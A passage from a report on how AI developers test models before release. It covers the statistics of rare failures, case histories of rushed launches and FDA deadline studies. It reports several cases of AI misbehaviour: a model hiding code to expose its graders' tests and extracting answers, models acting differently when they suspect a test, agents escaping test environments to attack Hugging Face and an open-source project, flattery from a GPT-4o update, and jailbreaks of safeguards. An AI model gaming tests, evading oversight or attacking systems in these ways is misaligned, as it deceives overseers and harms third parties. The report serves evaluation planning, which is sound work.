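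Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest results in a test. Their forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 for requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across their main experiments, the forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. This is good performance for a method that predicts things it has never observed, but an error of a factor of ten could easily change a release decision.

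The method assumes that queries after launch resemble the test queries and that users don't adapt to the model's refusals. Jones and colleagues checked it only up to a thousandfold increase in queries. A product that answers billions of queries a day needs a much longer extrapolation, which they say would be too expensive to check.

Importance sampling estimates the rate of a rare event by making the event more common and then correcting for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering the internal activity of a copy of the model so that the copy gives harmful answers more often. Each harmful answer is then weighted down by how much likelier the copy was to give it, so an answer that the copy gives 100 times as often as the original counts as one hundredth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around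 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary trials without a failure would rule out only rates above 1 in 167. Each estimate covers a single query, and it will be too low if the original model can fail in ways that the altered copy almost never does. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators seldom have.

Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. They sample prompts, keep those with the worst answers, generate similar prompts from them and repeat. If one prompt in ten passes each of three stages, and a fifth of the last group produces the rare event, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. The method needs only ordinary access and as few as 200 queries. But it also needs a measure that rises gradually towards the failure, such as answer length, and many dangerous acts have no obvious intermediate step.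 The prompts are also artificial strings of words, and Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures are useful for comparing models but are not estimates of how often customers will see the behaviour.

A more speculative idea is to change the model instead of the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes fine-tuning a model so that its results on a small set of tasks accurately predict its worst results on a much larger set.

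All of these methods replace trials with assumptions. A planner can reasonably use them to decide where to investigate further, or to justify more safeguards when a forecast is bad. A good forecast is a weaker reason to remove a safeguard, because the assumptions about users are the most likely to fail after launch.

### Doubts that more trials leave in place

A million trials with a poor prompt measure precisely how a model does with that prompt, but they can underestimate the most it can do. A larger sample then only makes the underestimate look more certain. Charnock and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which evaluators see only the commercial version. Its safeguards can hide what the model is capable of, and its usage limits can keep the sample too small to be statistically meaningful.

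Testers can get some idea of how much capability a test has missed by recording the score after each round of elicitation. If the last three rounds of better tools and prompts did not change the score, it may be near the model's best. If the last round raised it by ten points, the score is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

Changes to the model after testing create a different gap. If testers ran 3,000 clean trials on an old version and 300 on the new one, the older trials count only if testers can argue that the two versions are similar enough. The 300 alone give a limit of 1 in 100. Behaviour can also change after release. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more within a single release than from one release to the next, though changes to OpenAI's instructions to the model may explain part of this.

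Models can also recognise tests. Williams and colleagues showed separate copies of GPT-5.2 records of the model's work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The main clues were crude, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py.

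Being able to spot a test when asked doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in one. But in tests of whether it would deceive or cheat, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned, without being asked, that it was probably in a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. This suspicion also seemed to affect its decisions more often in those tests than in replays. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, 3,000 trials without a failure limit only how often it fails while suspicious. Replays largely remove the clues that it is being tested, but they are a poor substitute for tests of rare, dangerous situations because real conversations seldom contain any.

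A test can also be too easy, as with the biology tests that OpenAI may retire. When a model gets nearly everything right, the result is only a lower limit on its ability, and rerunning the test gives the same limit.

### One model with three time horizons

Several of these problems occurred together in June 2026, when the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Its test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

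GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. In some tasks, it hid code in its early submissions that exposed the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
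|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the test |

Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model works within the rules, but it will understate the ability of a model that took a shortcut on a task it could have solved honestly. Counting it as success measures how often the model gets the desired result by any means, which may matter more to someone worried about an attacker. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data from several of the most informative long tasks. The higher figures are extrapolations far beyond the longest tasks.

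Running every task ten more times would narrow the 5-to-40-hour interval but would not settle which rule to use. For that, METR would have to close the loopholes and perhaps reword the tasks, since it believes that instructions and prompts also affect how often models cheat. The people who build the test can't do much of this work in the last week before a launch.

METR said that none of the figures was a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI systems that improve themselves. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend. Both are weaker evidence than a robust measurement would be, because OpenAI, the company under assessment, supplied the scores, and a trend is least useful for detecting a model that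 breaks it. OpenAI also had to approve the published text, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model cheating and concealing things, and OpenAI had reported it. METR thought the same monitoring would probably catch worse tendencies too. However, if the next model shows far fewer faults, it may be better behaved or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR says ordinary testing before release can't show which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

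### A trial with 153 novices

Trials with human participants avoid some of these problems because people do the work and the model isn't taking a test it could cheat on, but small samples again become a severe problem. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the making of a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either leading AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The models had no filters for dangerous biology.

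Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This doesn't mean the models were useless to novices, because with only nine successes in total, chance could easily hide a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

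Fewer participants finished than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and experts they surveyed had forecast 12% and 27%. The tasks turned out to be too hard, which has the same effect as a benchmark that is too easy, since almost everyone gets the same result.

In a statistical model combining results from all five tasks, AI help made success on a typical task an estimated 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes a moderate handicap, no effect and a large benefit, but an increase of more than about 2.6 times is unlikely. Participants with AI help also tended to get further through the steps of each task, so the results lean towards a small benefit.

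Halving the width of such an interval generally takes four times as many participants, here about 600. At best, the range would then be about 1.0 to 1.95, and it would probably be wider because part of the uncertainty comes from differences between the tasks. The laboratory stage alone lasted longer than the seven weeks for which a leading model typically stays ahead. GPT-5 came out on day 28 of the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the models under test changed while it ran.

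A larger sample would also not solve the elicitation problem. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model, and those who used the models more did no better on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this. Skilled users or newer tools might do much better. Hong and colleagues therefore say that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case, the figure a developer deciding on safeguards would most want.

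### Turning doubt into a written conclusion

For each risk, the planner should first write down the claim that the release depends on, in a form that a test could contradict. "The model is safe for agents" is too vague, but "The model deletes a customer's files without permission in fewer than 1 in 100,000 sessions" is specific enough. The planner then calculates what the test could rule out if everything passed, using independent prompts and allowing for failures that the grader misses. If even a perfect result would fall short of the claim, the planned test can't show that the claim is true.

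To choose between running more trials and designing a better test, a planner can imagine the same test with ten times as many trials and the same result. If that would settle the argument, the test needs more trials, which take money for computing or, when people do the work, both money and time. If sceptics would still raise the same objection, the money should go to a better test.

| Source of doubt | What would narrow it | What to write if it remains at launch |
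|---|---|---|
| Too few clean trials | Money | The 3/n limit and the number of failures it allows at the expected use |
| Failures too rare for any affordable sample | Some money, then forecasting | The forecast, its assumptions and how far anyone has checked the method |
| Prompts unlike real use | A better test, such as replayed conversations | A limit for the tested kind of prompt only |
| Score still rising with elicitation | Time for skilled staff | "At least this capable" |
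| Model changed after testing | Time for a retest | The old result, labelled with its version, and a list of changes |
| Model recognises the test | A better test | "Behaved well under test conditions; behaviour elsewhere unknown" |
| Cheating makes the score ambiguous | A better test with the loopholes closed | The result under each scoring rule |
| Test too easy | A harder test, built between releases | "Beyond the top of this test", treated as over the threshold |
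| Too few participants | Time and money | The whole interval, with the decision resting on its worse end |

An earlier METR report, on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, is a good model for the wording. METR gave a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement with respect to two named dangers, the automation of AI research and models that copy themselves out of control. It also stated what that judgement relied on, including that nothing critical had changed in how the model was built or trained, so a reader can see which new fact would overturn it.

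The procedure can be applied to three risks in an imaginary release, the first being that the model deletes files without permission. The developer expects 10 million agent sessions and will accept such deletions in at most 100 of them, or 1 in 100,000. Supporting that rate takes 300,000 test sessions with no unauthorised deletions. At an assumed $1 a session, the test would cost $300,000, more than the whole computing budget of the schedule worked out above. The developer pays for 30,000 sessions and sees none. It should record that there could be up to 1,000 unauthorised deletions in 10 million sessions, ten times its limit. It can find the money for the full test, or require customers to confirm every deletion and test that safeguard instead.

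The second risk is that the model can break into computer systems. It cheated on a third of the test tasks, and its score is below the threshold if cheating counts as failure and above it if cheating counts as success. More runs won't resolve this, and rebuilding the tasks would take longer than the schedule allows. The developer reports both scores, treats the model as over the threshold, and plans to rebuild the tasks before the next release.

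The third is that the model helps a novice make a biological weapon. A new laboratory trial would not finish in time, and a small one would probably end with an interval as wide as Hong and colleagues found. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The honest entry is "not ruled out", followed by the safeguards added for that reason. How much this should delay the launch depends on how severe the harm could be and what is lost with each week of waiting. If the developer writes "no evidence of significant help" instead, readers can't tell whether a large trial found nothing or nobody ran one.

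## What followed when AI releases and tests were rushed

AI developers have hurried several releases and tests since 2023. Public information about the results comes from company posts, journalists' interviews with staff, and outsiders who tried the models after launch. Haste caused a failure only if the developer cut work to meet a deadline and that work would probably have caught the fault. In most cases, there is good evidence for one of these conditions but little for the other.

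### GPT-4, Bing and GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. A month later, in *Our approach to AI safety*, the company said it had spent more than six months making the model safer after training ended. Critics have since compared OpenAI's later schedules with those six months. The comparison is a little unfair, because the six months included changing the model as well as testing it, while the later figures usually describe how long one group of testers had access.

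On 7 February 2023, five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited number of users. In March it confirmed that the chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4. Within days of the Bing launch, users had published long conversations in which the chatbot made threats and insisted on false claims. It also told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges and said that very long sessions could confuse the model. OpenAI's release of GPT-4 caused no comparable wave of complaints. This is the closest case to an experiment, because the same underlying model was released first with less preparation and then with more. But Microsoft had adapted its version for search and given it different instructions, which may explain the chatbot's behaviour better than the shorter preparation does.

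OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that safety staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date. According to the Post's sources, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. One source said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

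The Wall Street Journal added in September 2024 that some OpenAI staff had worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. Its sources said a fuller analysis after the launch found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. If they are right, the rushed testing produced a false negative. The error may not have affected the decision to release the model, however, because OpenAI's rules allowed it to release models rated Medium. The system card, published nearly three months after launch, gave GPT-4o that rating because of its persuasion score.

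In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had compressed months of safety testing into a week to launch GPT-4o ahead of Google. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death. The tests in the Post's report concerned dangers such as biological weapons, so running them for longer would not have shown how the model treats a distressed teenager over months of conversation. To blame the short week for his death, the family would need evidence that OpenAI would have run other tests given more time.

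### An update that passed its tests

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's unusually full account of one of its own failures. On 25 April 2025, the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on whether ChatGPT users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People often like being agreed with, and the new reward weakened an older one that had kept flattery in check. Before launch, the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version, but a few expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured flattery, so managers had to choose between the good results and the testers' impression. They chose to launch,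 and OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI doesn't say how many days the tests took or whether a deadline played any part. More days of the same tests would probably have made the update look even safer, because the trial measured whether users liked the replies, and flattery makes people like them. OpenAI had no test for flattery and no rule that let testers' doubts stop a launch. It has since said that it will treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release even when test results are good. The best argument for blaming haste is that a slower schedule might have given someone time to develop a test based on the testers' doubts.

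### Tests cut to days, and safety reports that came late

Two weeks before that update, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI now gave evaluators only days to test its most powerful models. *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, City AM's account of the report, says some evaluators had less than a week. One tester called the change reckless and said this was a time for more caution.

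The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had tested specially trained versions of only its older and weaker models for biological misuse, although it had committed to this kind of testing. The safety report on o3-mini included a result from these tests for GPT-4o but for no newer model. A former technical employee also objected that testers had worked on checkpoints that OpenAI then developed further. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, helped by automation.

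These complaints give reason to expect false negatives, because testing without that special training is less likely to bring out what a model can do. None of them identifies a fault that reached users.

Other models came out in 2025 before their safety reports, or without one. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March and published a short model card, Google's term for a system card, in mid-April. Elon Musk's xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

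A report can be late even if the testing was done on time, and Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. The report is usually one of the last tasks before launch and the only one a developer can finish afterwards without changing the product, so it is the easiest to postpone. When it is late, outsiders can't check the developer's decision during the weeks when most people first try the model.

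Nine days after GPT-4.1 launched, the technology site TechCrunch reported on work by the AI safety researcher Owain Evans. When researchers trained GPT-4.1 further on insecure computer code, it gave hostile or harmful answers more often than GPT-4o did after the same training. Businesses that planned to adapt the model would have wanted to know this, but they had no system card to consult. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have run that test with another month.

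### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the abilities of a research-only model when agents running on it got out of their test environment, reached the internet and exchanged messages. They found login details for Hugging Face, broke into its systems and reached private data. *OpenAI'da yapay zeka güvenliği ihmal edildi*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, relays OpenAI's review of the incident, published on 26 August. METR, which investigated separately, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them.

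The harm came from testing, before any release, and fell on another company. Risk planning that began at launch would have missed it. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI says it worked out only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

Two employees had warned of this kind of gap months earlier, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, published at the end of September 2026. In emails the newspaper saw, they told senior executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Speaking anonymously, the two employees said the company added no security measures as a result. They also said staff had raised similar concerns for months and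 managers had dismissed them or acted too slowly.

Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, told The New York Times that the company was committed to safety, took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some development while it strengthened protections for research and testing. By then, the company had also paused some training and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The newspaper disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

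No other AI case has such direct evidence that a release date overrode a safety concern. Employees named the missing measure, executives gave the release date as their reason for going without it, and closer monitoring should have caught the later failure sooner. Monitoring has to be in place before agent tests start, so adding it could well have delayed the tests.

Still, the emails concerned models that OpenAI meant to release, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model. No public document links the date of that test to a launch. A broader explanation is that OpenAI's security was weak everywhere. Researchers at the security company Hacktron told The New York Times that in July they had found a way into OpenAI's systems that could have exposed its staff's messages. OpenAI's security chief first called their efforts "pretty sad", then apologised, and the company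 paid them $6,500. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and a critic of the company, blamed very bad security and sloppy training methods, but said OpenAI's rivals were not much better. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked other systems.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government laboratory, had a similar accident in the same month. On 28 July it found that an agent it was testing had submitted a malicious change to a real open-source software project. AISI sells no models and so had no product launch to meet, although it often works to developers' schedules. Its monitoring raised an alarm about data leaving a test machine. Staff began investigating the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped every evaluation run and isolated the machines.

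The two incidents differ in scale and test conditions, so the comparison is rough. But if an evaluator without a launch date also let an agent reach a real target, a slower schedule would not have been enough to prevent such escapes. It might have given staff time to set up monitoring that would let them stop an escape within an hour instead of a week. Haste probably made the Hugging Face attack worse by leaving open a gap that staff had pointed out. The evidence that haste caused the attack is much weaker.

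### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and switched it off three days later. A small group of security partners had access to the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. In the public version, classifiers passed risky requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past the safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to demonstrate an exploit. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to US officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Anthropic cut off everyone because it had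 no reliable way to check nationality immediately, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. The 19-day interruption was more than a third of a typical seven-week lead.

The US government and Anthropic disagreed about what had gone wrong. The order gave no reason, according to Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said that applying the same standard to everyone would halt all new releases. It later reported that several weaker models could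 find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration.

Anthropic had an interest in playing the flaw down. But the government lifted the order after the company added one new classifier, which, by Anthropic's figures, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The government's worry went beyond Anthropic's testing. The White House had asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners because of the model's abilities, according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

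Anthropic says that its own staff, the US government, the UK institute and private firms spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards in the weeks before launch. This included an open contest with rewards, in which outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. If each hour counts as an independent trial, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one universal jailbreak for every 333 hours of attack. If the model has 100 million users and one in 10,000 of them attacks it for an hour, that adds up to 10,000 hours, about ten times as many as in the contest. The contest result therefore does not rule out users finding a universal jailbreak in the first week.

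The launch still showed signs of hurry. Anthropic wrote at the time that the UK institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in "a brief initial testing window". In the month before launch, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards, which suggests that the launch date depended on when the safeguards were ready. It also said it wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". It sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model, and the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

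Anthropic kept the early launch date by making the product less useful, at least for biologists and security professionals. The new classifier in June made it slightly less useful again, because it flags harmless coding requests more often. The launch plan protected both speed and safety, but customers can see the lost usefulness, unlike a skipped test.

The suspension seems to have depended less on the length of the testing than on the lack of an agreed view of how serious a narrow bypass is. The repair and negotiations together took 18 days, whereas if Amazon had attacked the final safeguards before the launch, Anthropic could have fixed the same fault in private, perhaps with a delay of a week or two. But Anthropic had warned that narrow bypasses would always exist, and another partner might have found a different one on day four. Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for judging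 bypasses and promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards.

### Cases that point the other way

Despite its long preparation, GPT-4 was released with a large gap in its safety protections. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach used a public translation service to put harmful requests into languages with relatively little text online, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 helped with 79% of the requests in at least one of these languages, compared with fewer than 1% in English. OpenAI had stated in its system card that it designed and tested its protections mainly in English. A week of testing in a dozen languages would have found the problem, while another six months of the same work would probably have missed it.

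Some quick releases seem to have gone well. OpenAI launched o3 within days of the Financial Times report. Outside evaluators had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. No widely reported harm has been clearly traced to the short testing of either model. Testers found faults in o3, including a tendency to cheat on tasks, but they did so before or around the launch.

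Seeing no serious harm after a few rushed releases is only weak evidence that rushing is safe. If ten such releases all passed without serious harm, the risk could still be as high as about one in four per release. And if testing missed a dangerous ability, the harm may come only when someone sets out to use it, possibly long after the developer has replaced the model.

### The cases side by side

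The last column gives a judgement on the evidence so far.

| Case | Reported testing time | What went wrong | Who reports it | Did haste cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot, February 2023 | Unknown | Threats and false claims in long conversations | Microsoft, users, journalists | Possibly; Microsoft's own changes are a rival explanation |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Over six months, including fixes | Weak refusals in less common languages | OpenAI; Yong, Menghini and Bach | No; testers worked mainly in English |
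| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week for catastrophic risks | Persuasion result reportedly too low | Washington Post, Wall Street Journal | Probably, for the wrong result; no proven harm |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Unknown | Flattery, encouragement of impulsive plans | OpenAI | Little sign of it; OpenAI had no test for flattery |
| o3, April 2025 | Days for some testers | No harm traced to the testing | Financial Times, through City AM and The Decoder | No known failure to explain |
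| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, 2025 | Unknown | Safety reports late or missing | The developers, TechCrunch | Possibly, for the late reports |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Thousands of hours over several weeks | Narrow bypass, then a 19-day suspension | Anthropic, Gold, Lawrence | Mostly no, though an earlier test by Amazon might have helped |
| OpenAI research model, July 2026 | Unknown | Agents attacked Hugging Face during a test | OpenAI, METR, The New York Times | Probably made it worse |
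| UK institute's test, July 2026 | Unknown | Agent submitted a malicious change to a public project | UK AISI | No sign of it |

Five of the nine rows have no testing time at all, and the times in the other four measure different things.

### How far the cases can be trusted

No published study appears to compare testing time with outcomes across AI models. The closest work is Frimpong's *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), which examines governance documents, public statements and reports about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. He argues that competition can weaken the authority of safety and ethics reviews even while the reviews continue. For example, shorter development cycles can reduce a review to a formality, or reviewers can lose the power to challenge a decision. The staff warnings at OpenAI fit both descriptions. But Frimpong was exploring how organisations work and doesn't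 claim to isolate causes. He also selected companies that already had public disputes of this kind, so his study doesn't show how often a hurried review leads to harm.

A statistical study of whether haste leads to more serious incidents would need far more releases than exist. If 2.5% of unhurried releases led to a serious incident and haste doubled the risk to 5%, researchers would need about 900 releases of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Five developers that each release a model every seven weeks produce about 37 a year, so the study would take 50 years. If haste raised the risk from 10% to 30%, 64 releases of each kind would be enough, and the study could take under four years. A moderate effect could therefore go undetected for decades, even if a very large one could be found fairly soon.

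Who chooses to speak also skews the public evidence. Employees go to newspapers when they think their company got something wrong, not when a hurried test went smoothly. Developers publish how many hours testers spent but seldom which tests they dropped. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a Norwegian research centre's comparison of system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The centre assessed how open and checkable the documents were but did not test the models, so even a good mark would be little guide to what a developer left out. Developers also miss some incidents. When OpenAI reviewed its records in September 2026, it found cases where its models had accessed the internet without authorisation and nobody had noticed at the time.

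The hardest problem in measuring the effect of rushing is that the strongest models are probably both the most rushed, because rivals are closest behind, and the most dangerous. In an invented example, a strong model has a 30% chance of a serious incident and a weak one has a 5% chance, regardless of how long it is tested. Developers release ten of each and rush eight of the strong models and two of the weak ones. The ten rushed models would cause an expected 2.5 incidents and the other ten 1.0, so rushing would appear to make models two and a half times as dangerous even though it had no effect.

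The bias can also run the other way. A developer that is worried about a model may test it for longer, so longer testing is then associated with more problems, much as patients who see the most doctors tend to be the sickest. GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 may be examples, since each was the most capable model its developer had offered to the public. Comparing models of similar ability would reduce both biases but leave even fewer cases.

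Developers could produce better evidence without waiting for more accidents. A developer that drops a test to meet a date can run it after launch, on the version it released, and record whether the result would have changed the decision to release. This doesn't delay the launch, and because it compares a model with itself, differences in ability between models don't matter. The reported reanalysis of GPT-4o's persuasion score was the only test of this kind in these cases. Sharing twenty such results with an outside body would reveal more about what short testing misses than another twenty launches would.

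## What deadlines did to safety in medicines, spaceflight and software

AI developers have released too few models for anyone to measure what a rushed schedule does to safety. Drug regulators, space agencies and software companies have worked to deadlines for decades, and researchers have counted what went wrong afterwards. Some programmes in these fields also sped up without an obvious loss of safety, which helps show what that requires.

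### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a new medicine, reviewed drugs without time limits until 1992. After patients and drug companies complained that it was too slow, Congress let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. In return, Congress set limits of six months for drugs that met an urgent need and twelve months for others, and cut the second limit to ten months in 1997. The FDA had to finish nine in ten reviews on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

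In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before its review deadlines with drugs it approved at any other time. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the strongest warning on an American drug label. FDA staff disputed the finding in a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, which had published the paper, and the journal printed a correction. Carpenter then repeated the analysis with three new colleagues and more years of data.

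Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, first checked whether the limits had affected the timing of FDA decisions. Using data on 1,034 drugs from 1950 to 2008, they estimated how likely the agency was each month to approve a drug still under review. For urgent drugs with a six-month limit, approval was eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month the likelihood had fallen to a twelfth of its peak. There was no such peak before 1992. For standard drugs, the peak came in month twelve and moved to month ten when Congress shortened the limit. It is hard to explain this pattern by anything other than the limits.

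Carpenter and colleagues then followed 337 drugs after approval. The table compares drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines with all the others. The intervals come from the standard errors they published.

| Later event | Drugs approved just before the limit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | Odds 6.9 times as high | 1.5 to 32 |
| New black-box warning | Odds 3.3 times as high | 1.2 to 8.7 |
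| Safety alerts | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Company stops selling a dosage form | Odds 1.5 times as high | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The first interval is very wide because safety withdrawals are rare. If 2 in 100 ordinary drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons, the central estimate would mean about 12 in 100 for drugs approved just before the limit, with an interval of 3 to 39.

An alternative explanation is that a drug that raises many questions is more likely to be still under review when the deadline approaches, and may be riskier however long the review lasts. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the novelty of the drug, the company's experience and the year, and they also compared matched pairs of similar drugs. They could not adjust for the reviewers' concerns, and they acknowledge that no study of this kind can remove every such bias.

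Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli responded in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 data contained several clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables (other factors that could explain the link). After they corrected the data and added such variables, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also signed the FDA's 2008 letter, so they were defending their own agency. Their objection still deserves weight, because there were so few withdrawals that a handful of wrongly coded drugs could easily create or erase a result like this one. The deadlines clearly changed the timing of FDA approvals, but whether they made drugs less safe is still in dispute.

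Carpenter and colleagues suggest how the deadlines might have affected safety. The FDA settles the wording of a drug's label near the end of a review, and it often consults outside experts at about the same time. In a 2003 government survey, staff said that the deadlines led them to rush labels and made it harder to consult those experts. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were less likely to go before an expert committee than earlier drugs. The incentives also favored speed, because a missed deadline was visible and would quickly lose the agency money, whereas a poor decision might damage its reputation years later or not at all.

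Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) avoided some of the confounding by studying informal deadlines, such as the end of the year. Their paper, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that 18.64% of approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than twice the share that an even spread would give. Approvals also surged at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges were linked to significantly more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, particularly the drugs that regulators had rushed most. The calendar has no obvious connection with how dangerous a drug is, so this is better evidence than the two-month comparison. It isn't conclusive, because regulators could be leaving their most difficult cases until the end of the year.

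Cohen and colleagues propose either requiring regulators to spread approvals more evenly or letting them put some drugs from busy periods into a "holding tank" for a second review before final approval. The holding tank would cause less delay than slowing every review, since it would hold back only the decisions most likely to have been rushed.

Extra money accounted for most of the FDA's faster drug reviews. Its drug centre grew from 1,041 staff in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and the fees paid for part of that growth. If the quality of reviews suffered, it did so in the last few weeks before a deadline. It took years to find out, because drug problems emerge slowly. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, a study of medicines for rare diseases that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2018, reports that the first serious safety event came on average four years after approval. AI developers, by contrast,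 often replace a model within months.

### NASA's small, cheap missions

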